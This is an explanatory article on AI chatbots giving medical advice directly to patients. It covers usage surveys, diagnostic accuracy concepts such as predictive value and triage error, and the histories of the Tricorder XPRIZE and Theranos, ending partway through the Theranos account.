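# AI medical advice given directly to patients, and the lessons of failed consumer diagnostics

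## What it takes to show that medical advice is sound

Direct-to-patient medical advice is advice, or a test result, that reaches a person without a clinician reviewing it first. Home pregnancy tests and health websites have supplied it for decades. A growing share now comes from general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which are AI systems built to converse on any subject, including health. Before chatbots, inventors and companies promised automated diagnosis several times and mostly fell short. How relevant those failures are to chatbots depends on what went wrong in each, and judging that requires some of the terms doctors and laboratories use when they test a medical claim.

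### Who asks chatbots about their health

KFF (2026), a US organisation that researches health policy, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. More had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), though many search engines now show AI-written summaries. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults said they used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey from June 2026, found that 34% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 25% use them to work out what is causing a symptom. The British government's *Non-technical summary* (2025) of AI in health care gave a much lower figure for the UK, nearly one person in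 ten.

The companies' own counts are worldwide. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, reports that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health-care questions, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so in a given week. By July the weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing, handle over 50 million health questions a day.

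Totals like these can combine questions about real symptoms with homework. For *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot by purpose. They found that 41% sought general information, 12% were for academic work, and 19% were personal questions about symptoms, test results or conditions that someone actually had. The team treats the 19% as a minimum, since a person who asks how a drug works may well be taking it. One in seven of the personal questions concerned someone other than the user, often a child, parent or partner, so the chatbot received the symptoms secondhand.

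Anthropic searched 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 for people asking what they should do in their own lives. About 38,000 qualified. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that health and wellness made up 27% of those, which works out to less than 2% of all the conversations.

People use AI for health mainly because it is fast. In KFF's March poll, 65% of the people who had used AI for health called wanting quick advice a major reason. Fewer cited the cost of seeing a provider (19%) or the lack of a regular provider or an appointment (18%), though 38% of users under 30 cited lacking a provider or appointment. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Questions spread evenly around the clock would give much the same result, because clinics with those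 hours are closed for 63% of the week if they open at weekends and 73% if they don't. In the Microsoft data, the share of health conversations about symptoms and emotional troubles rises in the evening and at night, which is better evidence of a night-time pattern.

Many people ask AI about their health before they have seen a provider. In the March poll, 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with one. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a survey that Gallup ran in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% reported skipping a provider they would otherwise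 have seen because of what the AI told them, which West Health projects to about 14 million Americans. Skipping a visit for a cold saves time for patients and providers, but it can be fatal if the problem is a heart attack, and a survey of users can't establish whether the AI's advice was right.

### Measurement, validity and utility

A diagnostic claim can fail in three separate ways. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes, illustrates all three.

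Analytical validity is the accuracy of the measurement. A PSA test has it if the machine reports the correct amount of PSA in the tube, and reports the same amount when a technician runs the sample again. Clinical validity is how well the result matches the patient's true condition. PSA does worse here, because infection and harmless enlargement of the prostate also raise it, and many men with a high reading have no cancer. Clinical utility is whether using the result leaves patients better off. Even a correct PSA result can lead a man to have surgery that risks incontinence, for a tumour that would never have caused him problems.

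Each claim needs its own kind of study. A laboratory checks a measurement by running the same samples through an established method and comparing the results. Researchers checking clinical validity need a reference standard, which is a better way of finding out who has the disease, such as a biopsy. Showing clinical utility usually requires a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients at random to get the test or not, then compare what happens to the two groups. Such trials are the slowest and most expensive of these studies, but they come closest to measuring what patients care about.

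A chatbot works from the user's account of what is wrong rather than a blood sample, so the closest equivalent of analytical validity is whether it draws out the facts that matter and gives the same advice when the facts are the same. Clinical validity applies more directly, but the reference standard is hard to obtain. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of an AI agent that interviews people about their symptoms, collected 13,917 conversations and asked participants, at the outset and again two weeks later, what diagnoses a health-care provider had given them. This ties the software's answers to real patients' illnesses, but it leaves out people who never saw a provider, who probably had milder complaints or less money. The comparison also assumes that the provider was right and that the participant reported the diagnosis correctly.

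Exam scores are weaker evidence than any of this. Language models do well on medical licensing questions, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues caution that strong scores do not always carry over to real use. Exam questions present facts already selected as relevant, whereas patients have to make that selection themselves.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The probability that a person with a positive result has the condition is a different measure, called the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people who take the test.

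Suppose 10,000 people use a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of them have the condition.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Negative result | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 positive results are true, or about 16%. In general, with prevalence meaning the share of users who have the condition:

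positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here the chance that a positive result is correct is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so 5% of the healthy is more people than 95% of the sick. Negative results are almost always right (9,405 of 9,410), but this is weak evidence that the device works, because one that told every user they were healthy would be right 99% of the time without finding anyone who was sick.

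If the same test is used in a hospital clinic where family doctors have already picked out the suspicious cases, so that 20% of the people tested have the condition, its positive predictive value rises to 83%. A maker who proves a product on hospital patients and then sells it to the general public should therefore expect far more false alarms per true case, and a buyer who sees only "95% accurate" on the box has no way to know this. Better sensitivity hardly helps at 1% prevalence, where even a test that missed nobody would be right in only 17% of its positive results. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would bring that figure to 49%.

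### Triage and written test cases

Users often want to know what to do next more than what illness they have. Triage is deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. In KFF's March poll, 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor about their physical health, which is a triage question. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than that.

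Anyone testing a triage tool has to report both under-triage and over-triage, because it is easy to eliminate either one alone. A tool that sent every user to the emergency department would never under-triage anyone. Testers also use different denominators, counting under-triage among the cases that needed urgent care and over-triage among those that could have waited. Under-triage is more frightening, but over-triage also does harm. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) points to crowded emergency departments, where patients wait longer and fare worse.

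Researchers usually measure these errors with vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. For example, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 vignettes to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, and had three doctors review each for the level of care it called for (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Digital Health, 2026). Vignettes are inexpensive, and a tester can put the same one to a system many times. They can also cover emergencies that nobody could ethically leave to software in a live trial. Their weakness is that they are tidy, because the writer has already decided which facts belong in the case.

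Hua and colleagues tried to make their test cases more like real conversations by releasing each one a piece at a time. In one example, a user says they feel dizzy and asks what to do. At that point the reply should mostly ask for more information. Weakness on one side of the body would make the case an emergency, while brief self-care advice might be enough if the user had skipped a meal and the dizziness soon passed. The team tested 11 language models, giving them a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented. When the correct response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies kept to that, and the models often recommended a level of care before they had enough information to choose one. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because a language model drafted the cases from real consultations and medical questions, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student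 and a medical trainee. Another automated step assigned each reply a single action, even when the reply mixed warnings with questions.

### What a clinician adds

When a result is doubtful, a doctor or nurse first asks the patient questions, such as when the symptom started, whether it wakes them at night, and whether anyone in the family has had it. A well-chosen question can help in much the same way as a second test. If the 590 people with positive results in the example above took a second test, as good as the first and with unrelated errors, about 90 true positives and 25 false ones would remain. The chance that a positive is real would rise from 16% to 78%.

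Clinicians also examine patients by pressing on the abdomen and listening to the chest, and they notice when someone who describes mild discomfort is grey and sweating, which the patient would be unlikely to type. A doctor who is unsure can repeat the test next week, or tell the patient which changes mean they should come straight back, so that a wrong first guess may be caught before it does harm.

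Doctors who give medical advice have a licence and, usually, insurance. A licensing board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, and a patient injured by a negligent doctor can seek compensation that an insurer will pay. Chatbot makers offer advice on different terms. Microsoft, for example, states that Copilot "is not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases". Whether medical device law applies to a product depends largely on its intended use, which is judged from its maker's claims and conduct.

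A chatbot's advice should be compared with what the patient would have done without it. Someone who cannot get an appointment might otherwise use a search engine, ask a relative, or wait. For someone who would have gone to the clinic in the morning, the comparison is with everything the clinic would have done, including any mistakes its clinicians would have made. The same advice could leave the first person better off and the second worse off.

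### Four earlier promises

The Tricorder XPRIZE, which ran from 2011 to 2017, was a $10 million contest to build a portable device that people could use to diagnose themselves at home. Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, sold consumers blood tests that it claimed to run on a few drops from a fingertip. Online symptom checkers are websites and apps where users enter their symptoms and get a list of possible conditions, advice on where to seek care, or both. IBM's Watson for Oncology software recommended treatments for cancer patients.

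These cases differ greatly. Theranos involved fraud, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of deceiving investors. Careful trial design cannot protect the public from a company that lies about its results. The Tricorder was a contest in which teams built prototypes to meet the organisers' targets, so a team could miss the prize without any patient having relied on its device. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals for their doctors to use, so a clinician stood between the software and the patient. Symptom checkers are the most similar to chatbots because they also answer the public directly, but most of them work through a fixed set of questions, while a chatbot responds to whatever the user types.

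## The Tricorder XPRIZE, 2011 to 2017

The XPRIZE Foundation, a US nonprofit that runs prize competitions, announced its tricorder contest in May 2011. The charitable foundation of Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, funded the contest. In *Star Trek*, a tricorder is a handheld scanner that diagnoses patients almost instantly. XPRIZE wanted a real one that would diagnose people at least as well as a panel of board-certified physicians.

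### The rules

According to Comstock's *With final guidelines, Tricorder X Prize is on*, XPRIZE first required a finished device to detect 13 core diseases, plus three that each team chose from a list of 12. The device also had to monitor five vital signs (blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen) and weigh less than five pounds (2.3 kg). It could not rely on help from medical professionals, such as call centre staff. First prize was $7 million, second $2 million and third $1 million.

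The list of diseases later became shorter. According to Qualcomm's *Q&A* with its chairman, Paul Jacobs, the finalists had to cover ten core conditions and three elective ones. *A Q&A with the Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE Winners* (Gronowski, Haymond and colleagues, 2018) explains that one of these 13 was the absence of disease, which leaves 12 diseases. In 2015 the list still included stroke, tuberculosis and hepatitis A, according to *Live Long and Measure* (LaFee, 2015). None of these three is among the 12 diseases that the winning device diagnosed. Stroke is a serious omission for a home device, because treatment has to start within hours. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the device gave only "preliminary indications" of the 12 diseases it covered.

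Consumer experience counted for 45% of the score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Race to Build a Real-Life Version of the "Star Trek" Tricorder*, the winner would be the team with the best diagnostic score among the five that consumers liked best. The most accurate device could therefore lose if consumers ranked it sixth for appearance and ease of use. This emphasis was practical, because a patient who attaches a good sensor incorrectly will get a wrong answer. Kellogg reports in *Giving Their All* that teams had unexpected trouble with steps as simple as closing a lid or placing a chip in an analyser.

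The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, set up a help desk where 18 volunteers advised the teams.

### The two finalists

Two of the 312 teams that joined reached the last round. One was Final Frontier Medical Devices, a small group from Pennsylvania led by Basil Harris, an emergency doctor, and his brother George, a network engineer. Their kit, DxtER, used a tablet to ask about symptoms and guide the user through the sensors. A chest sensor recorded heart rhythm and temperature. A wrist sensor measured pulse and blood oxygen, and estimated blood sugar, haemoglobin and white cell counts without drawing blood. The kit also included a digital stethoscope and a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out.

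The team began with the software. The brothers spent a couple of months turning Basil Harris's emergency room reasoning into if-then rules, then checked the rules against hundreds of patient charts. Harris told GeekWire that the first version did well on some conditions and poorly on others, and the team revised it several times. The measurements taken without drawing blood were less accurate than a laboratory's, but Harris thought they were good enough to help choose follow-up tests.

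The other finalist, Dynamical Biomarkers Group, had about 50 doctors, scientists and programmers, and support from the Taiwanese government and the phone maker HTC. XPRIZE describes the team's kit as three modules connected to a smartphone: a vital-signs monitor, a blood and urine test kit, and a scope for taking images. An app asked questions and told the user which tests to do.

HTC called the device DeepQ, and its researchers published some of the methods behind it. *Context-Aware Symptom Checking for Disease Diagnosis Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kao, Tang and Chang, 2018) describes software that learns by trial and error which symptom to ask about next. It earns a point for a correct diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one. The point is worth less after each extra question, so the software learns to stop when another answer is unlikely to help. The team's previous version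 ranked the right disease first 48% of the time, across 73 diseases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that the researchers tested that system on simulated data.

A second figure, for ear infections, comes from Chang's *Knowledge-Guided Data-Centric AI in Healthcare* (2022), which reports about 88% accuracy for an image classifier trained on 1,195 photographs that seven specialists collected at one Taiwanese hospital. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the photographs and tested it on the rest. This shows that it could classify new photographs from the same collection, but not ones taken by a parent holding the scope in a child's ear. Chang gives a reason to doubt that it could, citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that a model trained on Stanford's medical images would fail at a hospital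 down the street. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the complete tricorder.

### Testing in San Diego

The University of California San Diego tested the devices, with physicians on hand for emergencies. Its volunteers already had a diagnosis, according to the hospital group Corewell Health, and had to use the devices on themselves without help. The scorers could then compare each device's diagnosis with the known one.

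The 2015 plan called for three volunteers per condition on each device, so few that a device that detected a disease only half the time would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. For the final round, each team built 45 kits, and the consumer testing lasted six months.

XPRIZE (2017) said the testing had the same rigour and protocols as a clinical trial. Kellogg reports that Jessica Chang, who designed the contest, told laboratory scientists it was a consumer test programme, not a clinical trial. In Comstock's *The Qualcomm Tricorder X Prize has its winner*, Harris said the contest was rigorous and modelled on a trial, "but it was still a competition and the FDA wants more data".

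### The result, and later accounts of it

No team met every requirement, so XPRIZE withheld the full prizes. In April 2017 it gave Final Frontier $2.6 million and Dynamical Biomarkers Group $1 million. Cloud DX, a Canadian company, received $100,000 for work outside the main criteria.

In its announcement, XPRIZE said the finalists had met "a majority of the benchmark criteria for diagnostic accuracy", but gave neither the benchmarks nor the scores. In another text, which the trade magazine MPO ran as *Winners Announced for Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE* (2017), XPRIZE said both teams had "nearly met" the benchmarks for the 13 conditions. Jacobs went further, saying that the teams' "combined efforts actually exceeded" them. These statements may be compatible. If each team passed on diseases where the other failed, their best results together could clear every benchmark even though neither device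 did, but a patient at home would have only one of the devices.

The best public accuracy figure for either complete device came from Philip Charron, a member of the winning team, who told Corewell Health that DxtER had been more than 70% accurate. Most of the volunteers had known illnesses, so the figure probably reflects DxtER's sensitivity more than its specificity. XPRIZE appears never to have published results for individual diseases. James Nichols, who directs clinical chemistry at Vanderbilt University's medical school, said in 2017 that laboratory experts still needed to see how the device performed.

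XPRIZE now credits DxtER with diagnosing up to 34 conditions. In its 2017 announcement, XPRIZE claimed 13, "to various degrees", and the contest tested no more than 13.

### False alarms across many tests

Checking for more diseases also creates more chances to be wrong. Suppose a device runs 13 separate tests on a healthy person, each with 95% specificity, so that each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 tests are clear is 0.95 multiplied by itself 13 times, or 51%. The other 49% of healthy users get at least one false alarm. For *n* tests with the same specificity:

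share of healthy people with a false alarm = 1 − (specificity)ⁿ

| Number of tests | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 13 | 49% | 12% |
| 34 | 83% | 29% |

To keep the share at 5% with 13 tests, each test would need a specificity of 99.6%. A maker could get closer to that by requiring stronger evidence before the device reports a disease, but the device would then miss more people who are ill.

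The 49% is an illustration, not a measurement of DxtER. The contest's thirteenth condition was having none of the 12 diseases, so only 12 tests were needed, which would give 46%. Real errors also overlap. A fever might set off the tests for both pneumonia and a urinary infection, so fewer people would get false alarms but some would get several. With 13 tests at 95% specificity, the share of healthy people who get at least one false alarm could range from 5%, if the same people failed every test, to 65%, if nobody failed more than one.

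Doctors limit the problem by testing mainly for what the symptoms suggest. The Taiwanese app similarly used a person's answers to choose the tests. Chung-Kang Peng, who led that team, told Comstock that they had "naively thought it was purely a technology problem". He said they had concluded that the software for screening and diagnosis mattered more than the algorithms for analysing images and signals.

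The San Diego testing was a poor test of how often the kits gave false alarms, because it included few healthy people. If every condition had the same number of volunteers, only one volunteer in 13 had no disease. The proportion of healthy people would probably be much higher among those using such a kit at home.

### What became of the devices

Neither finalist's kit appears to have gone on sale for home diagnosis. The Harris brothers founded Basil Leaf Technologies and began testing DxtER's sensors one at a time at a Pennsylvania hospital. They hoped to sell the kit for $200 to $400. WHYY's *Underdogs win cash to make 'Star Trek' device a reality* reports a deal for Lowe's hardware stores to stock it if the government approved it. In March 2018 the company was still seeking FDA approval, according to VISTA Today's *Paoli-Based Startup Seeks FDA Approval for Device That Can Identify 34 Illnesses*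 (2018). XPRIZE's current page on the contest lists its achievements but mentions no authorisation or sale. Peng's team planned a second version for 50 diseases and discussed using it in Chinese villages.

XPRIZE later reported that it paid out $4.7 million of the $10 million, including $1 million in earlier milestone prizes, and that the remaining $5.3 million went to programmes after the contest, mainly clinical testing in San Diego. It reports no accuracy results from those programmes. The Roddenberry Foundation added $1.6 million for further work, including a programme in Mozambique that gave Cloud DX's technology to health-care providers to help them diagnose tuberculosis and high blood pressure, so a clinician was again involved.

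Scanadu, a Silicon Valley company and one of the ten finalists XPRIZE chose in 2014, did put a device in people's homes. Its Scout was a small disc that users held to the forehead to measure vital signs. Scanadu raised $1.6 million for it from the public, and Higginbotham (2015) reported a further $35 million from investors and plans for a $199 consumer version. The FDA had not cleared the Scout, so Scanadu made the backers who were due one participants in a study and sent it to them as an investigational product. When the study ended in late 2016, the company disabled the devices. MedCity News reports that the company said FDA rules required this, but some customers were furious. Scanadu later changed its name to inui Health and won FDA clearance for a home urine test (MobiHealthNews, *inui Health, formerly Scanadu, announces FDA-cleared home urine testing platform*), a much narrower product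 than a tricorder.

### Whether the contest succeeded

XPRIZE says the contest "helped kick-start a movement toward consumer health tech". A prize can be worthwhile without producing a finished product. Scientific American's *Tricorder XPRIZE Competition Heats Up* said the aim was to encourage companies to commercialise the underlying technologies. Grant Campany, who directed the prize, argued that investors would not otherwise have funded such risky devices. The contest did attract outside effort. Charron said the Final Frontier team spent about half a million dollars of its own money and as many as 24,000 hours. HTC's researchers continued to publish work on automated diagnosis.

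It is doubtful how much credit XPRIZE can claim for the wider movement toward home diagnostics. Companies were already building home devices that did one job before the contest's final testing. In 2015, for example, IEEE Spectrum listed a $75 heart monitor from AliveCor that attached to a phone and flagged irregular rhythms. Nobody knows how many of the later devices would have been built without the prize. The contest probably did speed up research on combining many tests in one kit.

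The prize's design also helped the organisers recognise and acknowledge failure. XPRIZE announced its requirements before the teams built their devices, and a university that was not competing ran the tests. The organisers could therefore tell that the devices fell short, and they withheld most of the prize money. However, they relaxed the requirements during the competition, and without published scores outsiders cannot tell how close the teams came.

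A full score would not have made DxtER a medical product. The judges scored diagnosis, vital signs and consumer experience, none of which shows whether users end up healthier. Approval was also harder for the whole kit than for its parts. A laboratory can check a sensor's readings, but the kit diagnoses illnesses and prompts users to act on the diagnosis. Harris told GeekWire that the FDA was still working out how to regulate that. He expected the first commercial kits to guide medical staff rather than work on their own. When laboratory scientists asked the teams in 2017 how the results should be used, every team said a medical professional should be involved.

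## Theranos and blood tests sold to consumers, from 2013

Unlike the tricorder finalists, who never put their kits on sale, Theranos tested the blood of paying customers for about three years. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 after dropping out of Stanford, and ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who became its president in 2009. They promised to run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and to do so faster, more cheaply and more accurately than laboratories that draw blood from a vein.

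### The promise and the machines

In 2010 Theranos and the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to offer Theranos tests in Walgreens stores. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2018), alleged in a complaint against Balwani that he and Holmes had told Walgreens their analyser could do about 90% of the tests a large central laboratory does. Testing began at a Walgreens in Palo Alto in September 2013, but the analyser, called the miniLab, was not ready, and Theranos never used it on a patient's sample.

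The company fell back on an older device, the Edison. It handled one sample at a time and could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance such as a hormone. To offer more finger-prick tests, Theranos staff spent the two months before the launch adapting commercial analysers that normally need blood from a vein. The SEC gave this breakdown of a menu of more than 200 tests:

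| Where the test ran | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Edison | 12 at most |
| Commercial analysers modified for finger-prick samples | 50 to 60 |
| Standard laboratory equipment, or an outside laboratory | more than 100 |

The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which reviewed the criminal convictions on appeal, gives the same figure for the Edison as these allegations. It also describes how Theranos hid its use of the other machines. Investors and other important guests gave blood in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, which then ran a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on commercial equipment. Holmes admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to favourable reports about the technology. She had falsely described these reports to Walgreens as the companies' independent validation.

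Many customers could see that Theranos had not kept its promise of finger-prick tests, because they had blood drawn from a vein. This was one reason Walgreens reduced the number of stores offering the service. Customers had no similar way to check whether their results were correct.

### The oversight gap

Two US agencies share responsibility for laboratory tests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies laboratories under a 1988 law, CLIA, which sets standards for staff and quality control and requires regular inspections and proficiency tests. In a proficiency test, a laboratory analyses samples sent from outside to show that it gets acceptable results. The FDA reviews medical devices, including the test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories.

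A test that a laboratory designs and runs itself falls between the FDA's regulation of devices and CLIA's regulation of laboratories. Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA long maintained that such tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. In the 1970s, specialists at a single hospital typically prepared these tests by hand in small batches. By the 2010s, a single laboratory could sell them nationwide. CLIA inspectors check whether a laboratory performs its tests competently, but CLIA doesn't address clinical validity, and the FDA didn't require accuracy data before a laboratory started selling a test.

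Theranos's arrangement with Walgreens made use of this. The SEC alleged that in 2011 Walgreens executives warned that putting analysers in stores might require FDA approval for the device and a laboratory certificate for every store. The next year, the companies agreed that stores would collect the blood and Theranos would test it in its own central laboratories until the approvals came. The FDA eventually intervened over the "nanotainer", the tiny tube that held the finger-prick sample. An inspector judged it to be an uncleared medical device, and Theranos largely stopped finger-prick testing, according to Parloff (2016), in *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study*.

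At its launch, Theranos advertised "clinician-directed" tests, which a doctor or other clinician had to order. In 2015 Arizona, where Theranos did most of its business, passed a law the company had lobbied for that let people order laboratory tests themselves. After the law took effect that July, customers could receive results without their doctors knowing. Doctors could not have spotted every faulty result, but a doctor who received a surprising one might have compared it with the patient's symptoms and repeated the test.

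The FDA tried to close the gap in May 2024 with a rule that treated laboratory-developed tests as devices. It planned to phase in the requirements over four years, ending with review before sale, and to exempt many existing tests from most of them. The agency estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 such tests, and that the rule would cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over two decades. Laboratory groups sued. They could point to useful tests that had started in laboratories, including those for the BRCA mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer. The FDA conceded that higher costs might leave laboratories with less to spend on new tests.

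On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down nationwide. The judge held that a "device" in the statute is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service, much as a radiologist provides a service with the help of an X-ray machine. The FDA had replied that CLIA covers how well a laboratory runs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. The agency did not appeal, and it formally rescinded the rule in September 2025. Papagiannopoulos concludes that clinical validity remains unregulated at the federal level for most of these tests, and that closing the gap will probably take an act of Congress, which has considered several bills and passed none.

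The judge described tests that a physician requests for a particular patient, which is a poor description of a test that a shopper orders in a pharmacy. Review before sale would probably have stopped most of Theranos's finger-prick tests, because after two months of adapting other companies' machines, the company would have had little evidence to submit.

### How the failures came to light

Theranos did not let outside scientists test its methods through peer review, so its own staff were the first people in a position to see the problem. *Startup Ethics*, an article on the conduct of the company's scientists and engineers, recounts the testimony of Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate who joined in October 2013. Before testing a patient's vitamin D, Cheung ran a quality-control sample, which contains a known amount of the substance, on one of the company's Edison machines. A reading more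 than two standard deviations from the known value counted as a failure. The Edison failed twice in a row. A working machine fails this check about one time in 20, so two failures in a row should happen only about once in 400 attempts. According to *Startup Ethics*, a colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out the result.

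Cheung testified that staff often deleted quality-control readings as outliers and that nobody had defined an outlier. If staff can delete whichever readings fail, the check can no longer catch a bad machine. The defence had some success in limiting this evidence. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, Cheung conceded that she mostly compiled data for others to analyse and did not know several of the relevant policies. But other employees also testified that the Edison consistently failed quality control.

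Cheung also testified that the results Theranos gave regulators during her time there came from conventional methods, not the Edison. That would explain how the lab could satisfy outside checks while using a device that failed the lab's internal checks. She left around April 2014 and later reported her concerns to CMS.

The public first learned of the problems in October 2015, when the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about the accuracy of Theranos's devices. CMS inspectors had already made an unannounced visit to the company's laboratory in Newark, California, and they finished their on-site work on November 20. By then, Theranos had been selling tests for 26 months.

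Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) found that the Theranos laboratory failed five of the main federal conditions. The most serious failure was in haematology, which includes blood counts and clotting tests. CMS said it posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. The agency's definition of that term, quoted in The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016), includes violations likely to cause serious injury or death. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 US laboratories surveyed had a haematology deficiency. Fortune (2016) reported that 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control in a six-month period.

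The other four conditions concerned the laboratory's analytic systems, its director, its technical supervisor and its testing personnel. The personnel condition requires a laboratory to have enough qualified people to run complex tests.

Theranos sent CMS a plan to correct these problems, and CMS rejected it in March 2016. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) goes through the plan point by point. CMS had cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison until May 15, 2014, eight months after the launch. Theranos responded with data but did not explain what rules its staff had followed. For several other faults, it wrote both "Not enough patient data available for meaningful analysis" and "No patient impact is expected", without explaining how it could expect no impact when it lacked the data to check. One form recorded a quality check on a culture medium four days before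 the medium arrived.

Theranos also proposed to void Edison results from any period in which the coefficient of variation of its control samples exceeded 30%. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of repeated readings divided by their average. At 30%, if the average reading is 100, about one reading in three would be below 70 or above 130.

The laboratory's failures extended beyond the Edison to commercial equipment. CMS noted that in one round of proficiency testing in 2014, four of Theranos's five results for troponin, a protein used to diagnose heart attacks, fell outside CMS's acceptable range. Theranos had run those tests on a Siemens analyser. Much of the haematology finding also concerned commercial equipment and supplies, including blood-count machines with missing calibration records. An established device can give bad results in a badly run laboratory, so replacing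 the Edison would not have been enough to make the service safe.

### The Mount Sinai comparison

The first independent study of Theranos's service, *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, appeared in the Journal of Clinical Investigation in March 2016. Kidd, Schadt, Dudley and their co-authors at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix. In July 2015, each participant gave 14 samples for 22 common tests, for a total of about 18,500 possible measurements. Six of each person's samples went to LabCorp and six to Quest, the two largest independent laboratory companies, and two finger-prick samples went to Theranos.

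| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The percentages come from IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds* (2016), which also reports that Theranos failed to get a result from 2.2% of samples, compared with almost none at the other two. Kidd and colleagues' figure of 1.6 times is a ratio of odds (abnormal results divided by normal ones), and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 1.5. On a panel of 22 tests, a healthy customer would have received on average 2.7 abnormal results from Theranos and 1.7 from the others.

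Running many tests on healthy people, as a tricorder would, produces many false alarms, which worry them and take up their time. *Wellness testing in blood donation* gives a hypothetical example from today's growing market in consumer-ordered tests. A blood donor with no regular doctor receives an automated "abnormal" flag for liver enzymes because of recent exercise, and makes two emergency department visits before a repeat test comes back normal.

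The study could not establish which laboratory was right. Results for 15 of the 22 tests differed significantly between services, and the researchers were surprised at how much even LabCorp and Quest disagreed. Theranos objected that the study did not compare the results with those of a reference laboratory such as the Centers for Disease Control's. Frederick Kiechle, a pathologist not involved in the study, agreed that this would have improved it, but told Parloff it was about as well organised as possible given how little Theranos disclosed. Theranos also argued that drawing blood from a vein first could have spoiled the finger-prick samples. The researchers answered that half the time they had taken the finger-prick samples first.

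The disagreement was more worrying for cholesterol and other blood fats, where the researchers thought it was large enough that doctors could wrongly start or withhold statins. The Edison could not run these tests, so the finger-prick results probably came from a modified commercial analyser. Because every volunteer was healthy, the study did not measure how often Theranos missed a disease.

### Two years of withdrawn results

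Kingshuk Das, whom Theranos had named laboratory director by February 2016, reviewed data from its Edison device. Law & Crime reports that Das testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use" and that he had told Holmes so. Holmes blamed the way the laboratory had run its controls. Das voided two years of Edison results, according to Telecare Aware's *Theranos’ denouement*. Holmes's lawyers later tried to keep the voiding from the jury, citing a rule that protects people who voluntarily fix a safety problem. The trial judge found that the decision to void the results had not been voluntary, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

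Theranos voided or corrected more than 830,000 results in all, about 11% of the total, according to *Theranos Agrees to Two Year Ban, Refunds Every Arizonan* (Brennan, 2017). It sold about 1.5 million tests to more than 175,000 people in Arizona, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *AG Brnovich Obtains $4.65 Million for Arizonans Who Purchased Theranos Blood Tests*. Although 830,000 is more than half of 1.5 million, the two sources are probably consistent, because one test can produce several results, as a blood count does.

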